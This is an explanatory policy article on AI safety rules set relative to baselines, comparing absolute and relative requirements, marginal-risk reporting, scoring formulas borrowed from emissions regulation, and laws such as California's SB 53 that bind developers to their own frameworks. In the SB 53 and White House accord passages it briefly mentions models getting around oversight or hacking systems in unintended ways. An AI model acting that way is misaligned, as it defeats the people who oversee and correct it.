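# AI safety requirements set relative to developers' existing practice, and how baselines are gamed

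## What it means to set a safety requirement relative to a baseline

A regulator can set an AI safety requirement in two basic ways. An *absolute requirement* fixes a level that every developer must reach, whatever that developer or its competitors do now. A *relative requirement* obliges each developer to match or beat a reference level chosen for it, called the *baseline*, so the requirement changes when the baseline changes.

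Water use in a drought shows the difference. A city could cap every household at 300 liters a day, or it could tell every household to use 10 percent less than last year. Under the cap, a family that uses 250 liters doesn't have to change anything, and one that uses 600 must halve its use. Under the percentage rule, the first family must cut to 225 liters, while the second may still use 540. The percentage rule is easier to introduce, because nobody faces an impossible change and the city doesn't have to work out how much water a household needs. But it rewards households that wasted water last year by giving them higher limits. To reduce this problem, the city could add a *floor*, an absolute minimum standard that applies however low the baseline is (here, no household may use more than 400 liters). It could also sort households into *tiers*, classes that each share one set of duties, such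 as small flats and large houses with gardens.

Baselines in AI safety are looser than the one in the percentage rule. Some laws hold developers to commitments they wrote themselves, some company policies refer to what competitors do, and many risk assessments compare a new model with something older. No AI law appears to set a numerical target based on a developer's own past practice, so most of the measured evidence on how firms manipulate baselines comes from other fields, such as energy and banking.

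### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

These rules apply to *frontier AI developers*, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The definition of "frontier" can itself be relative or absolute. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) instead sets a fixed threshold, defining a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A committee of the California State Assembly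 had earlier set the revenue threshold at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. Its main element is the *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. *Safeguards* (some sources call them mitigations) include filters against misuse, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a stolen copy.

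The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, describes a process in its survey *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that begins with the developer testing the model. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer should restrict or pause deployment, and in some cases training too.

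These frameworks began as voluntary documents. The research organization METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At Seoul the sixteen signatories promised to publish their own frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each company, rather than the governments, was to choose its own thresholds, with outside input. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

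Legislators then built on what the companies were already doing. In the findings that open its law, California states that major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but leaves most of its content to them. In the European Union, a developer can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires a framework that meets specified criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and new voluntary pledges continue to appear. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal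 controls and independent audits. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### Which baseline?

Four kinds of baseline turn up in AI law and company policy.

- The developer's own practice. California's duty to comply with one's own framework is the clearest case: what a company owes depends on what it has written down.
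- Competitors' practice. Several companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones.
- An earlier or existing model. A tester may compare a new release with the same company's previous model, or with models that anyone can already download.
- The world before modern AI. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI.

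California's law also contains a version of the pre-AI baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses an absolute measure of severity: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. But the definition excludes risk from information that the public could get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Information that a model repeats from a textbook is therefore excluded, while information available only from other general-purpose models still counts.

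A baseline of this sort can describe either practice or risk, and the two are easy to confuse. A baseline of practice records which safeguards are in place, while a baseline of risk estimates how dangerous things already are. Suppose a developer's filters stop nine in ten dangerous requests to its current model, and nine in ten to its successor. Measured against the baseline of practice, nothing has got worse. But if the successor's answers are twice as likely to lead to a working weapon, the risk from the requests that get through has doubled.

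A safety requirement set relative to a baseline can loosen when a careless company enters the market, because the company lowers the general standard of safeguards and raises the general level of danger. Developers can then more easily meet a rule that they protect their models as well as their peers do, since the standard is lower, or a rule that they add little to the existing risk, since that risk is higher.

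That second formula depends on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, as opposed to its total risk:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk at the baseline

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate marginal risk. Analysts first describe a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a power company, and quantify its parts as if language models did not exist, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review. They then estimate the same scenario with language models in it, and the difference is the marginal risk. The method works less well for scenarios where an AI system itself escapes control, because there is no earlier rate of such events to subtract.

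The choice of baseline can greatly change a model's marginal risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack was 1 percent before modern AI, is 3 percent with the models now on sale, and will be 3.5 percent once a new model comes out. The new model's marginal risk is 2.5 percentage points relative to the pre-AI world and 0.5 points relative to the present. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "low marginal risk" cannot tell which baseline the developer used. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers do not consistently specify it.

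### The case for relative rules

Developers' starting points differ widely. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. They measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. A single minimum score of 40 percent would fail every company, and a minimum of 8 percent would fail none. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on each criterion would score 54 percent, so there is a lot of room to improve using practices that at least one firm has already adopted. Safeguards also take money and time, and a rule that starts from each developer's position can require progress without making everyone take the same expensive step at once.

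Regulators also know less than developers about what AI models can do and how people use them, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A regulator that imposed a fixed limit on risk would have to check each company's estimates, and perhaps produce its own. Basing the requirement on existing practice lets the regulator use some of the companies' expertise. But governments hold the intelligence about hostile groups and society's weak points, so a baseline drawn only from company practice will not reflect it.

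AI also lacks the agreed absolute safety levels that other industries have. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI has few past disasters from which to estimate such rates. Agreeing on a number would also require agreement on how to value lives and future generations, and on how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Companies have not set clear levels themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will tolerate.

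The last argument, made in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), is that total risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend on context, while a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. For example, testers may be able to show that a model doubles a novice's chance of completing one of the steps in building a biological weapon even if no one knows how many groups want to build one, because that number affects both sides of the comparison equally. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparison in a more ordinary case, when an organization is replacing an existing process with an AI system and has no record of which past decisions were right.

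For models whose weights anyone can download, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) favors measuring added risk against existing tools, because a model that copies cheap and accessible capabilities adds little. However, it notes that most current evaluations still don't measure models systematically against such baselines. A regulator who learns that a model doubles a risk also needs to know how large the risk was to begin with, since doubling a negligible risk may be fine but doubling a serious one may not be.

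### The case for absolute rules

Harm depends on the level reached, not on the size of the improvement. The reservoir in the drought runs dry once households have used a certain number of liters, even if every household cut its use by a tenth. Similarly, a developer that doubles the strength of very weak safeguards may still have weak safeguards.

Relative rules work well when the baseline is already tolerable and stable. European transport regulation has one such rule, GAMAB (French initials for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That seems sensible for a railway with a long accident record. Frontier AI has no comparable record, and its baseline can shift with each release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) raises the concern that shifting baselines could let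 total risk rise undetected across the industry.

If a requirement lets each new model add half a percentage point to the risk that exists at its release, ten models can add five points while all meeting the requirement. Alaga and Chen make this argument about baselines that include existing AI. With a pre-AI baseline, a developer would detect this accumulation if it counted the combined effect of all the models and not just its own. The case against relative requirements is therefore weaker when the baseline stays fixed.

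People can also set an absolute limit before they know the result. Koessler and colleagues argue that a company with a finished model has strong reasons to decide that its risk is acceptable, and that a limit set in advance makes this harder. An absolute limit also rules out the excuse that a competitor is less safe. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

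An absolute limit, however, is only as reliable as the risk estimates used to apply it. Koessler and colleagues concede that AI risk estimates are still unreliable and that a hard limit would tempt companies to produce low ones. They recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the thresholds, which developers can test more reliably. Under their sample limit, a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The maximum increase is absolute, but applying it requires an estimate of the baseline likelihood.

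The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can measure the level of danger well enough to enforce a limit on it. If someone can, the case for absolute rules is hard to rebut. Until someone can, regulators will probably rely on comparisons, and much depends on who controls the baseline.

A developer can comply with the letter of a relative rule but defeat its purpose in two ways. The first is *baseline gaming*, in which the developer changes its conduct, its reporting or the wording of its policy so that the baseline becomes easier to meet. This includes the *ratchet effect*, in which a company holds back now because good performance would raise its later requirements. The second applies where the rule has tiers, and the developer moves into a tier with lighter duties or deliberately stays in one.

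## How a graded requirement is calculated from existing practice

Suppose a regulator scores the safety practice of three developers on an index from 0 to 100, and A scores 80, B scores 50 and C scores 20. To turn these scores into requirements for next year, the regulator has to decide what the index measures, whose practice forms the baseline, which years count and whether to measure the baseline again later. It must also decide how much improvement to demand, whether to add a floor, and how to treat a developer with no record. Depending on these decisions, A could be required to score anywhere from 50 to 96.

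### What the index measures

The index could count spending, procedures or results. Spending on safety staff, computing time and outside testers is easy to add up, but a developer can spend heavily on safeguards that don't work. Procedures, such as testing every model before release or giving one executive responsibility for risk, are a better guide and an inspector can check them, but a company can follow them carelessly. Results, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model answers, are closest to actual harm but hardest to measure, because the worst outcomes are rare and testers only find the attacks they think to try.

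Rules based on results often measure them per unit of output. The climate rules of Alberta, Canada, the clearest legal example of own-practice baselines, limit *emissions intensity*, the greenhouse gases an industrial facility releases per unit of production. EDF (2015), an American environmental group, noted that such a rule lets a facility's total emissions grow as its production grows. The same could happen in AI. Suppose a developer improves its filters so that they miss one dangerous request in 1,250 instead of one in 1,000, a 20 percent fall in the miss rate. If the number of dangerous requests doubles in the same year, the number that get through still rises by 60 percent.

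### Whose practice, and from which years

If each developer serves as its own baseline, the baselines are 80 for A, 50 for B and 20 for C. If the regulator uses the peer average, the requirement is 50 for everyone, so B already complies and A could let its practice slip by 30 points and still comply. If the regulator uses the best performer's level, everyone must reach 80. The peer average also depends on which developers are included. If the regulator left C out because it is small, the average would rise to 65 and B would be 15 points short.

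The choice of years can matter as much as the choice of companies. Suppose C's 20 is the average of its scores of 10, 20 and 30 over three years. A requirement to improve by 20 percent comes to 24 if the regulator uses the average, and to 36 if it uses the latest year. An average smooths out unusual years, but it reflects older practice. The Government of Alberta's *Standard for Developing Benchmarks* (2021) generally uses 2013 to 2015, with exceptions for industries in which those years were unusual or the data were poor. It uses 2015 alone for mined bitumen and a five-year set for bituminous coal. Groups of small oil and gas sites may choose their own two or three years from a three-year window.

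AI companies' practices change faster than those of coal mines. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, ranks Meta fourth, up from sixth in the previous edition, and xAI seventh, down from fourth. A regulator that took its baseline from the previous edition would have had these two companies in the wrong order within months.

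The regulator can also measure the baseline once and keep it for a set period (a *fixed baseline*), or measure it again each year from recent practice (a *rolling baseline*). Suppose C jumps from 20 to 60 in one year. With a fixed baseline and a 20 percent improvement rule, C must reach only 24 the following year. With a rolling baseline it must reach 72, which gives C a reason not to jump. A rolling peer average depends on what the leader does. If C rises to 50 and A stays at 80, next year's average is 60, but if A falls to the 50 that the rule allows, the average stays at 50 from then on.

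A requirement can rise over time even if its baseline is fixed. The regulator can announce a schedule in advance, such as 20 percent above the original score this year and 25 percent next year, without measuring the baseline again.

### How much improvement, and whether to add a floor

"Improve by 20 percent" has at least two meanings. The regulator can demand 20 percent on top of the developer's own score, or it can demand that the developer close 20 percent of the gap between its score and 100:

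requirement = 1.2 × own score

requirement = own score + 0.2 × (100 − own score)

The own-score formula sets requirements of 96, 60 and 24 for A, B and C, and the gap formula sets 84, 60 and 36. B's requirement is the same under both because its current score is exactly halfway up the scale. Under the own-score formula, A must gain 16 points and C must gain 4, while under the gap formula A must gain 4 and C must gain 16. The own-score formula can also set a requirement above the maximum score. If A reached 96 and the regulator measured it again, A would need to score 115 on a 100-point scale.

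A regulator can choose between these formulas without noticing, simply by deciding what the index counts. Suppose it counted failures instead of good practice, so that A scored 20, B 50 and C 80. An order to cut failures by 20 percent would bring them to 16, 40 and 64, which is 84, 60 and 36 on the original scale. A 20 percent improvement therefore requires the largest gain from A when the index counts good practice, and from C when it counts failures. Emissions rules count something harmful, so they follow the gap formula.

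Under either formula, C would improve slowly for a field that changes as fast as AI. If the regulator measured C again every year and C made only the required improvement, C would pass A's present score of 80 after eight years under the own-score formula and after seven under the gap formula.

A floor directly requires C to improve. If each developer must meet its own current level or 40, whichever is higher, the requirements are 80, 50 and 40. C must then double its score, and the others must not fall below their current scores. But the regulator has to know that 40 is a tolerable score, and relative rules are attractive mainly when nobody knows what score is tolerable.

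A new developer, D, has no record to improve on. If the regulator scores D at zero, a rule requiring a 20 percent increase in its own score would require nothing of D. The gap formula would require a score of 20, the floor 40, the peer average 50 and the best performer's level 80. Alternatively, the regulator could give D a grace period to build a record before the rule applies.

### Who bears the burden

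The table shows what each rule requires of each developer and the total improvement, in points, that the rule produces if no developer's practice gets worse.

| Rule | A (now 80) | B (now 50) | C (now 20) | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on own score | 96 | 60 | 24 | 30 |
| Close 20% of the gap to 100 | 84 | 60 | 36 | 30 |
| Peer average | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Best performer's level | 80 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
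| Own level or 40, whichever is higher | 80 | 50 | 40 | 20 |

Three of the rules obtain the same total of 30 points, but from different companies. Under the peer average, all 30 come from C, while under the own-score formula, more than half come from A.

Points also tend to cost more as a score rises, because companies usually do the cheap things first. Suppose that each point up to 50 costs $1 million, each point from 50 to 80 costs $3 million, and each point above 80 costs $10 million. Under the own-score formula, A pays $160 million, B $30 million and C $4 million. Under the gap formula, A pays much less but still the most, at $40 million, while B pays $30 million and C $16 million. Under the peer-average formula, the same 30 points cost $30 million, all paid by C.

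This is why early movers object to own-baseline rules. Because A reached 80 before anyone required it to, it must meet a higher requirement and pay more, while C, which did little, is allowed to continue doing little. A company that expects such a rule also has a reason to delay improvements until the regulator has measured its baseline.

The objection is strong, but it depends on the assumption that a one-point gain on the practice index prevents the same amount of harm at every company. If A builds the most capable models, an improvement from 80 to 84 at A might prevent more harm than an improvement from 20 to 36 at C, whose models can do less damage. The index doesn't measure capability. A regulator who wanted to put the heaviest duties on developers of the most dangerous models would do better to sort developers explicitly into tiers by how dangerous their models are than to rely on the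 best-behaved company also happening to be the most advanced.

### Formulas in force outside AI

Alberta first used own-practice baselines, then sector baselines, and now uses both. The Government of Alberta's *Specified Gas Emitters Regulation* (2007) limited each facility that emitted at least 100,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year to a percentage of its own baseline intensity. For facilities that already existed in 2000, EDF reports that the baseline was the average for 2003 to 2005 and the required cut was 12 percent. The limit for established facilities was still 88 percent of baseline in 2015, then fell to 85 percent in 2016 and 80 percent in 2017.

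The province then changed the baseline. According to the Government of Alberta's *Output-based Allocation System Engagement*, it was to move in January 2018 to a system that allocated emissions to industries in proportion to their output. The government's *Output Based Allocation System Discussion Document* justified the change on the grounds that dropping facility-specific rules would preserve the incentive for continuous improvement and drive "best-in-class performance".

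Companies are more likely to oppose sector baselines. Under an early version of the plan, facilities would have received permits based on the emissions of the best quarter of their industry. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A hard push to the left* pointed out that 75 percent of large emitters would, by definition, face a new net cost unless they changed their processes or moved away. Similarly, a best-performer rule for A, B and C would give two of the three companies reason to oppose it.

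In 2020 Alberta returned to own-practice baselines with a regulation known as TIER (an acronym, unrelated to tiers of duties). The formula for an existing facility is roughly:

limit in year *Y* = baseline intensity × (1 − reduction target)

reduction target = 10% + 1 percentage point for each year after 2020

A facility that emitted one tonne per unit in 2013 to 2015 could emit 0.90 tonnes in 2020, 0.89 in 2021 and 0.88 in 2022. The baseline is fixed and only the percentage changes, so a facility that cuts emissions faster than required doesn't face a stricter limit as a result. The baseline years were also over before the rule existed, so facilities could manipulate only the records of them. The tightening doesn't apply to some emissions, mainly those from chemical processes that the province had regarded as unavoidable.

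This time Alberta kept a sector benchmark alongside each facility's own. The government sets the sector benchmark at the average emissions intensity of the best tenth of facilities making a product or, where there are ten or fewer, at the level of the single best. A facility has to meet the less stringent of the two benchmarks, according to Alberta Environment and Protected Areas' *Annual TIER Compliance Workshop* (2026). Both benchmarks have tightened by 2 percent a year since 2023, according to a Government of Alberta presentation on the rules, and the rate for oil sands doubles in 2029 and 2030.

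A rule of this type would require each of the three developers to close 20 percent of its gap or reach the best performer's level, whichever is easier. A would have to reach 80, B 60 and C 36. The pairing works in the opposite direction from a floor, because it protects A from having to go beyond the best that anyone has achieved but does not raise C's requirement.

The Pembina Institute (2022), a Canadian clean-energy think tank, complained that thresholds based on each facility's own performance reward companies that have taken no action and punish those that moved first. The sector benchmark removes the penalty for moving first, at least for the best facilities, but it still rewards inaction. C gets the easiest target because it started out worst.

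Alberta also lets a facility over its limit comply by using credits from facilities that beat theirs, offsets from projects elsewhere, or payments into a provincial fund, at 95 Canadian dollars a tonne for 2025. For 2024, facilities settled 18.6 million tonnes in these ways, 5.8 million of them by payment. This makes sense for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. It would make much less sense for AI safeguards, because paying a rival that guards its model weights well wouldn't stop thieves from stealing a developer's own badly guarded ones.

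The US Clean Air Act takes its baseline for toxic air pollutants from the best performers. Under section 112, the Environmental Protection Agency cannot set a limit for existing sources that is weaker than the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of them, or by the best five in categories with fewer than 30 sources. The agency can set a stricter limit after considering cost. American lawyers call the minimum a "floor", but it is relative to what companies already do, so it will be low if they all do badly.

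Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, applies the best-performer idea to products such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Officials find the most energy-efficient product on the market in a category, allow for expected technical progress, and set a target for several years later. Each manufacturer must then meet the target on average across the products it ships. The years of notice make a demanding baseline easier to accept. Averaging would work poorly for AI, because a developer could offset one poorly protected model with several well-protected ones, even though the poorly protected model may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

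These laws differ in how they treat new facilities. In Alberta, a new facility has no limit until its third full year of operation. Its first limit is 95 percent of its own recent emissions intensity, and the required cut grows by five percentage points a year until it matches the cut required of established facilities. The province expects new plants to have cleaner equipment already, so it requires less improvement from them. The Clean Air Act is stricter with new sources than with old ones. New sources must match the best-controlled similar source from the start, because building controls in is cheaper than adding them later.

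For AI, the American approach looks safer. Alberta's grace period covers three years of emissions from one plant, a small share of the total. A new AI developer's first model could be nearly as capable as the leaders' latest, and a three-year grace period would cover several generations of models. But requiring new developers to match the best company's entire safety programme from the first day could keep out small firms, even those whose models pose little danger.

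### Whether anyone can score AI safety practice

All these formulas need a starting number. Emissions rules use tonnes, which have a true zero and mean the same at every facility. AI safety has two serious attempts at an overall score, one based on what companies have written and one on a wider range of evidence.

The research nonprofit SaferAI produced the first of these, the framework scores published by Stelling and colleagues. The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. A researcher scored each framework on every criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent, giving phrases such as "we may consider" lower marks than firm commitments. Two other researchers then checked all the scores for consistency.

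The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The indicators cover risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, preparation for extreme risks, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, judging the companies against absolute standards rather than against each other. The institute then averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

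| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Overall score, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 |
| G42 | 24% | not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | not graded |
| Magic | 11% | not graded |
| Naver | 10% | not graded |
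| Cohere | 8% | not graded |
| Z.ai | not scored | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not scored | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not scored | 0.33 |

The choice of formula matters as much with real scores as it did for A, B and C. Under the own-score formula, Anthropic would have to reach 41 percent and Cohere just under 10 percent. The average of the twelve framework scores is 19 percent, and seven companies fall below it. The Clean Air Act's method for small categories, which averages the best five, gives 26 percent, and only Anthropic and OpenAI reach it. Alberta's method, which uses the best tenth, rounded up here to two companies, gives 33.5 percent, and only Anthropic reaches it.

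"The best" can mean the best single company, which scores 34 percent, or a hypothetical company that copied the best answer to every criterion, which would score 51 percent overall (54 percent on risk treatment alone). Each practice behind the 51 percent is already in use at some company, but nobody has yet shown that one company can do them all at once.

It would be a mistake to use the framework scores in a percentage formula. The scores are judgments on a seven-step scale, so a company that scores 50 on a criterion can't improve by 20 percent, because the next step is 75. A score of 34 also doesn't mean twice as much safety as a score of 17. Percentage formulas need a scale on which such ratios are meaningful, and this one can at most put companies in a rough order.

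The scores are also based on what developers write, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. The scores also depend on whether a commitment is present, not on its quality. A developer could earn a high mark for defining capability thresholds while setting them so high that no dangerous model would cross them.

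On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers class as leading in capability. The leaders could perhaps learn from these companies. But companies with weaker models also face less pressure to carry out what they write, so they may find it easier to make ambitious promises, even though their promises matter less. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and the researchers disclose this possible conflict of interest.

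These documents also go out of date quickly. The researchers scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, but in February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with one that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. A baseline taken from the published score would therefore reflect a policy that is no longer in force.

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closer to measuring what companies do. For risk assessment, it looks at tests that companies carried out on their flagship models, not tests they promised. For current harms, it uses safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and the record of serious incidents. Both measure results, but they can diverge widely. The reviewers noted that companies with strong benchmark scores had still released products linked to serious harm, and they regarded good scores as little more than proof of basic functionality.

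But the index depends mostly on what companies choose to disclose, and the institute says it can't independently verify their claims. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Companies rarely publish what they spend on protecting model weights, so the index leaves out this spending, although stolen weights could make most other safeguards useless. The institute also concedes that safety culture is hard to observe and that the index may undervalue it.

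Another weakness of the index as a basis for a legal requirement is that reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts within an area, and their individual grades are confidential. If a regulator told OpenAI to raise its score of 2.28 by 20 percent, to 2.74, OpenAI could not work out which changes would get it there, and the target would be higher than any company's current score. The index also lists the 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another, an inconsistency that is harmless on a report card but would matter if a law attached duties to the grade. SaferAI's criteria are fixed and published, which avoids this uncertainty but creates another problem, because a company can see exactly which sentences to add to its framework to raise its score.

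The indicators can also change between editions. In 2026, the institute added two to the current harms area, one on major incidents and one on military use. That made the index more complete, but a company's grade in this area could now fall without any change in its behavior. A regulator using a rolling baseline would have to rescore past practice with the new indicators to avoid mistaking their effect for a change in the company's behavior.

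The two sets of scores rank the five companies they share in nearly the same order, differing only on whether Meta or Google DeepMind comes third. This agreement is weaker evidence because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its own assessment of frameworks. Another tracker, AI Lab Watch, differs more. It gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas SaferAI scored them one point apart. So the existing scores are probably good enough to distinguish leading developers from lagging ones. That might be enough to support a rule based on the best performers or to decide whom to inspect first, but it isn't enough to determine whether a developer has improved by 20 percent.

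A required percentage cut might work with a narrower measure. A regulator could have outsiders run the same set of attacks against each developer's filters every year and count how many succeed. This count has a true zero, so a 20 percent cut has a definite meaning. But it would cover only one safeguard, and the attacks would need constant updating, so the measure itself would still change over time.

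### No numerical own-practice baseline in AI law

No AI law, or published proposal for one, appears to score a developer's past safety practice and require a percentage improvement on it. California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice come closest, but they use frameworks without scoring them. Own-practice baselines like Alberta's therefore remain hypothetical for AI.

Google DeepMind's framework once included a numerical baseline, though for dangerous capabilities rather than safety practice. One capability threshold covered models that could speed up AI research itself. As Stelling and colleagues record, version 2.0 described this as substantially accelerating progress compared with 2020–2024 rates, and gave a doubling as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", so outsiders can no longer tell which years the company will compare with or how large an acceleration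 would count.

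## Laws that hold a developer to its own published safety framework

Like Alberta's climate rules, California's SB 53 sets a company's baseline from its own practice, but that baseline consists of written promises rather than tonnes of carbon dioxide. Two developers could take the same precautions and only one would break the law, because its framework had promised more.

### How SB 53 works

Under California's SB 53, the developer first writes a framework that must address ten subjects (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, reviews those safeguards before a release or heavy internal use, brings in outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and responds to serious incidents. It must also cover the developer's use of recognized standards and industry best practice,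 its internal governance, its procedure for updating the framework, and the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A company that doesn't mention outside assessors breaks the law, but it has probably complied if it writes that it consults them when it finds them useful. The list therefore determines which subjects the developer must cover, while the developer decides most of what to say about them, including how dangerous a model must be before it crosses a threshold.

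The developer then publishes the framework on its website. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. With each new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments under the framework, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

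Once a developer publishes its framework, it must follow it. If it doesn't, the state Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A materially false or misleading statement about compliance is a separate violation, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This exception covers only statements, and a developer that breaks its framework because it honestly misread the wording has no equivalent protection.

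The developer can also change the framework. It must review the document at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. Publication lets journalists, investors and legislators see and object to a weaker framework, but a developer that can tolerate the criticism can still lower its own baseline.

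Outsiders can read a framework but can't see whether the company follows it, so the law relies partly on employees. Staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents may report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections work best when the framework's promises are specific, because an engineer knows whether the company ran a promised test but may not be able to tell whether its safeguards were "appropriate".

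### What New York, Illinois and the European Union leave to the developer

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to the news site The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's deadline is an absolute requirement, but it doesn't affect how demanding a framework has to be.

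Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit for large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may find breaches that the company would have overlooked or excused. However, Gallagher points out that a company with a framework that is easy to meet would probably pass.

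The EU Code of Practice leaves developers less choice about process. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, with headings for independent external assessors, monitoring after release, record keeping, resource allocation and a healthy risk culture. But developers still have a lot of say over how much risk to accept. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its public summary under the Code and as its framework under SB 53, commits the company to keeping risks within "acceptable levels". Its risk assessment chapter gives no numerical limit and describes the tiers for some risks as exploratory.

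The White House accord of September 2026, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is a voluntary version of the same idea. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control. Each company sets up internal controls, assigns an internal team to check them, hires an independent auditor or evaluator, and has an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are meant to do. The item that comes closer to an absolute requirement is that the controls should ensure models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

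The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could still punish a signatory for breaking a public promise. If so, even a voluntary commitment carries some legal risk, which a company can reduce by keeping the commitment general.

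### The incentive to promise less

Suppose two developers each pay outsiders to attack a new model for 150 hours before release. One had promised 200 hours in its framework, and the other had promised "appropriate" testing. The first has broken the law and the second almost certainly hasn't, although the public got the same protection from both. The first developer could lower its risk of prosecution by changing its promise to "appropriate" testing, without making its model any safer.

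A developer's exposure to penalties grows with the number of checkable promises in its framework. If a framework has 40 of them, each with a 5 percent chance of being broken in a given year, the developer would average two violations a year and face up to $2 million in penalties. Cutting the list to ten would reduce the average to one violation every two years without any change in the developer's conduct.

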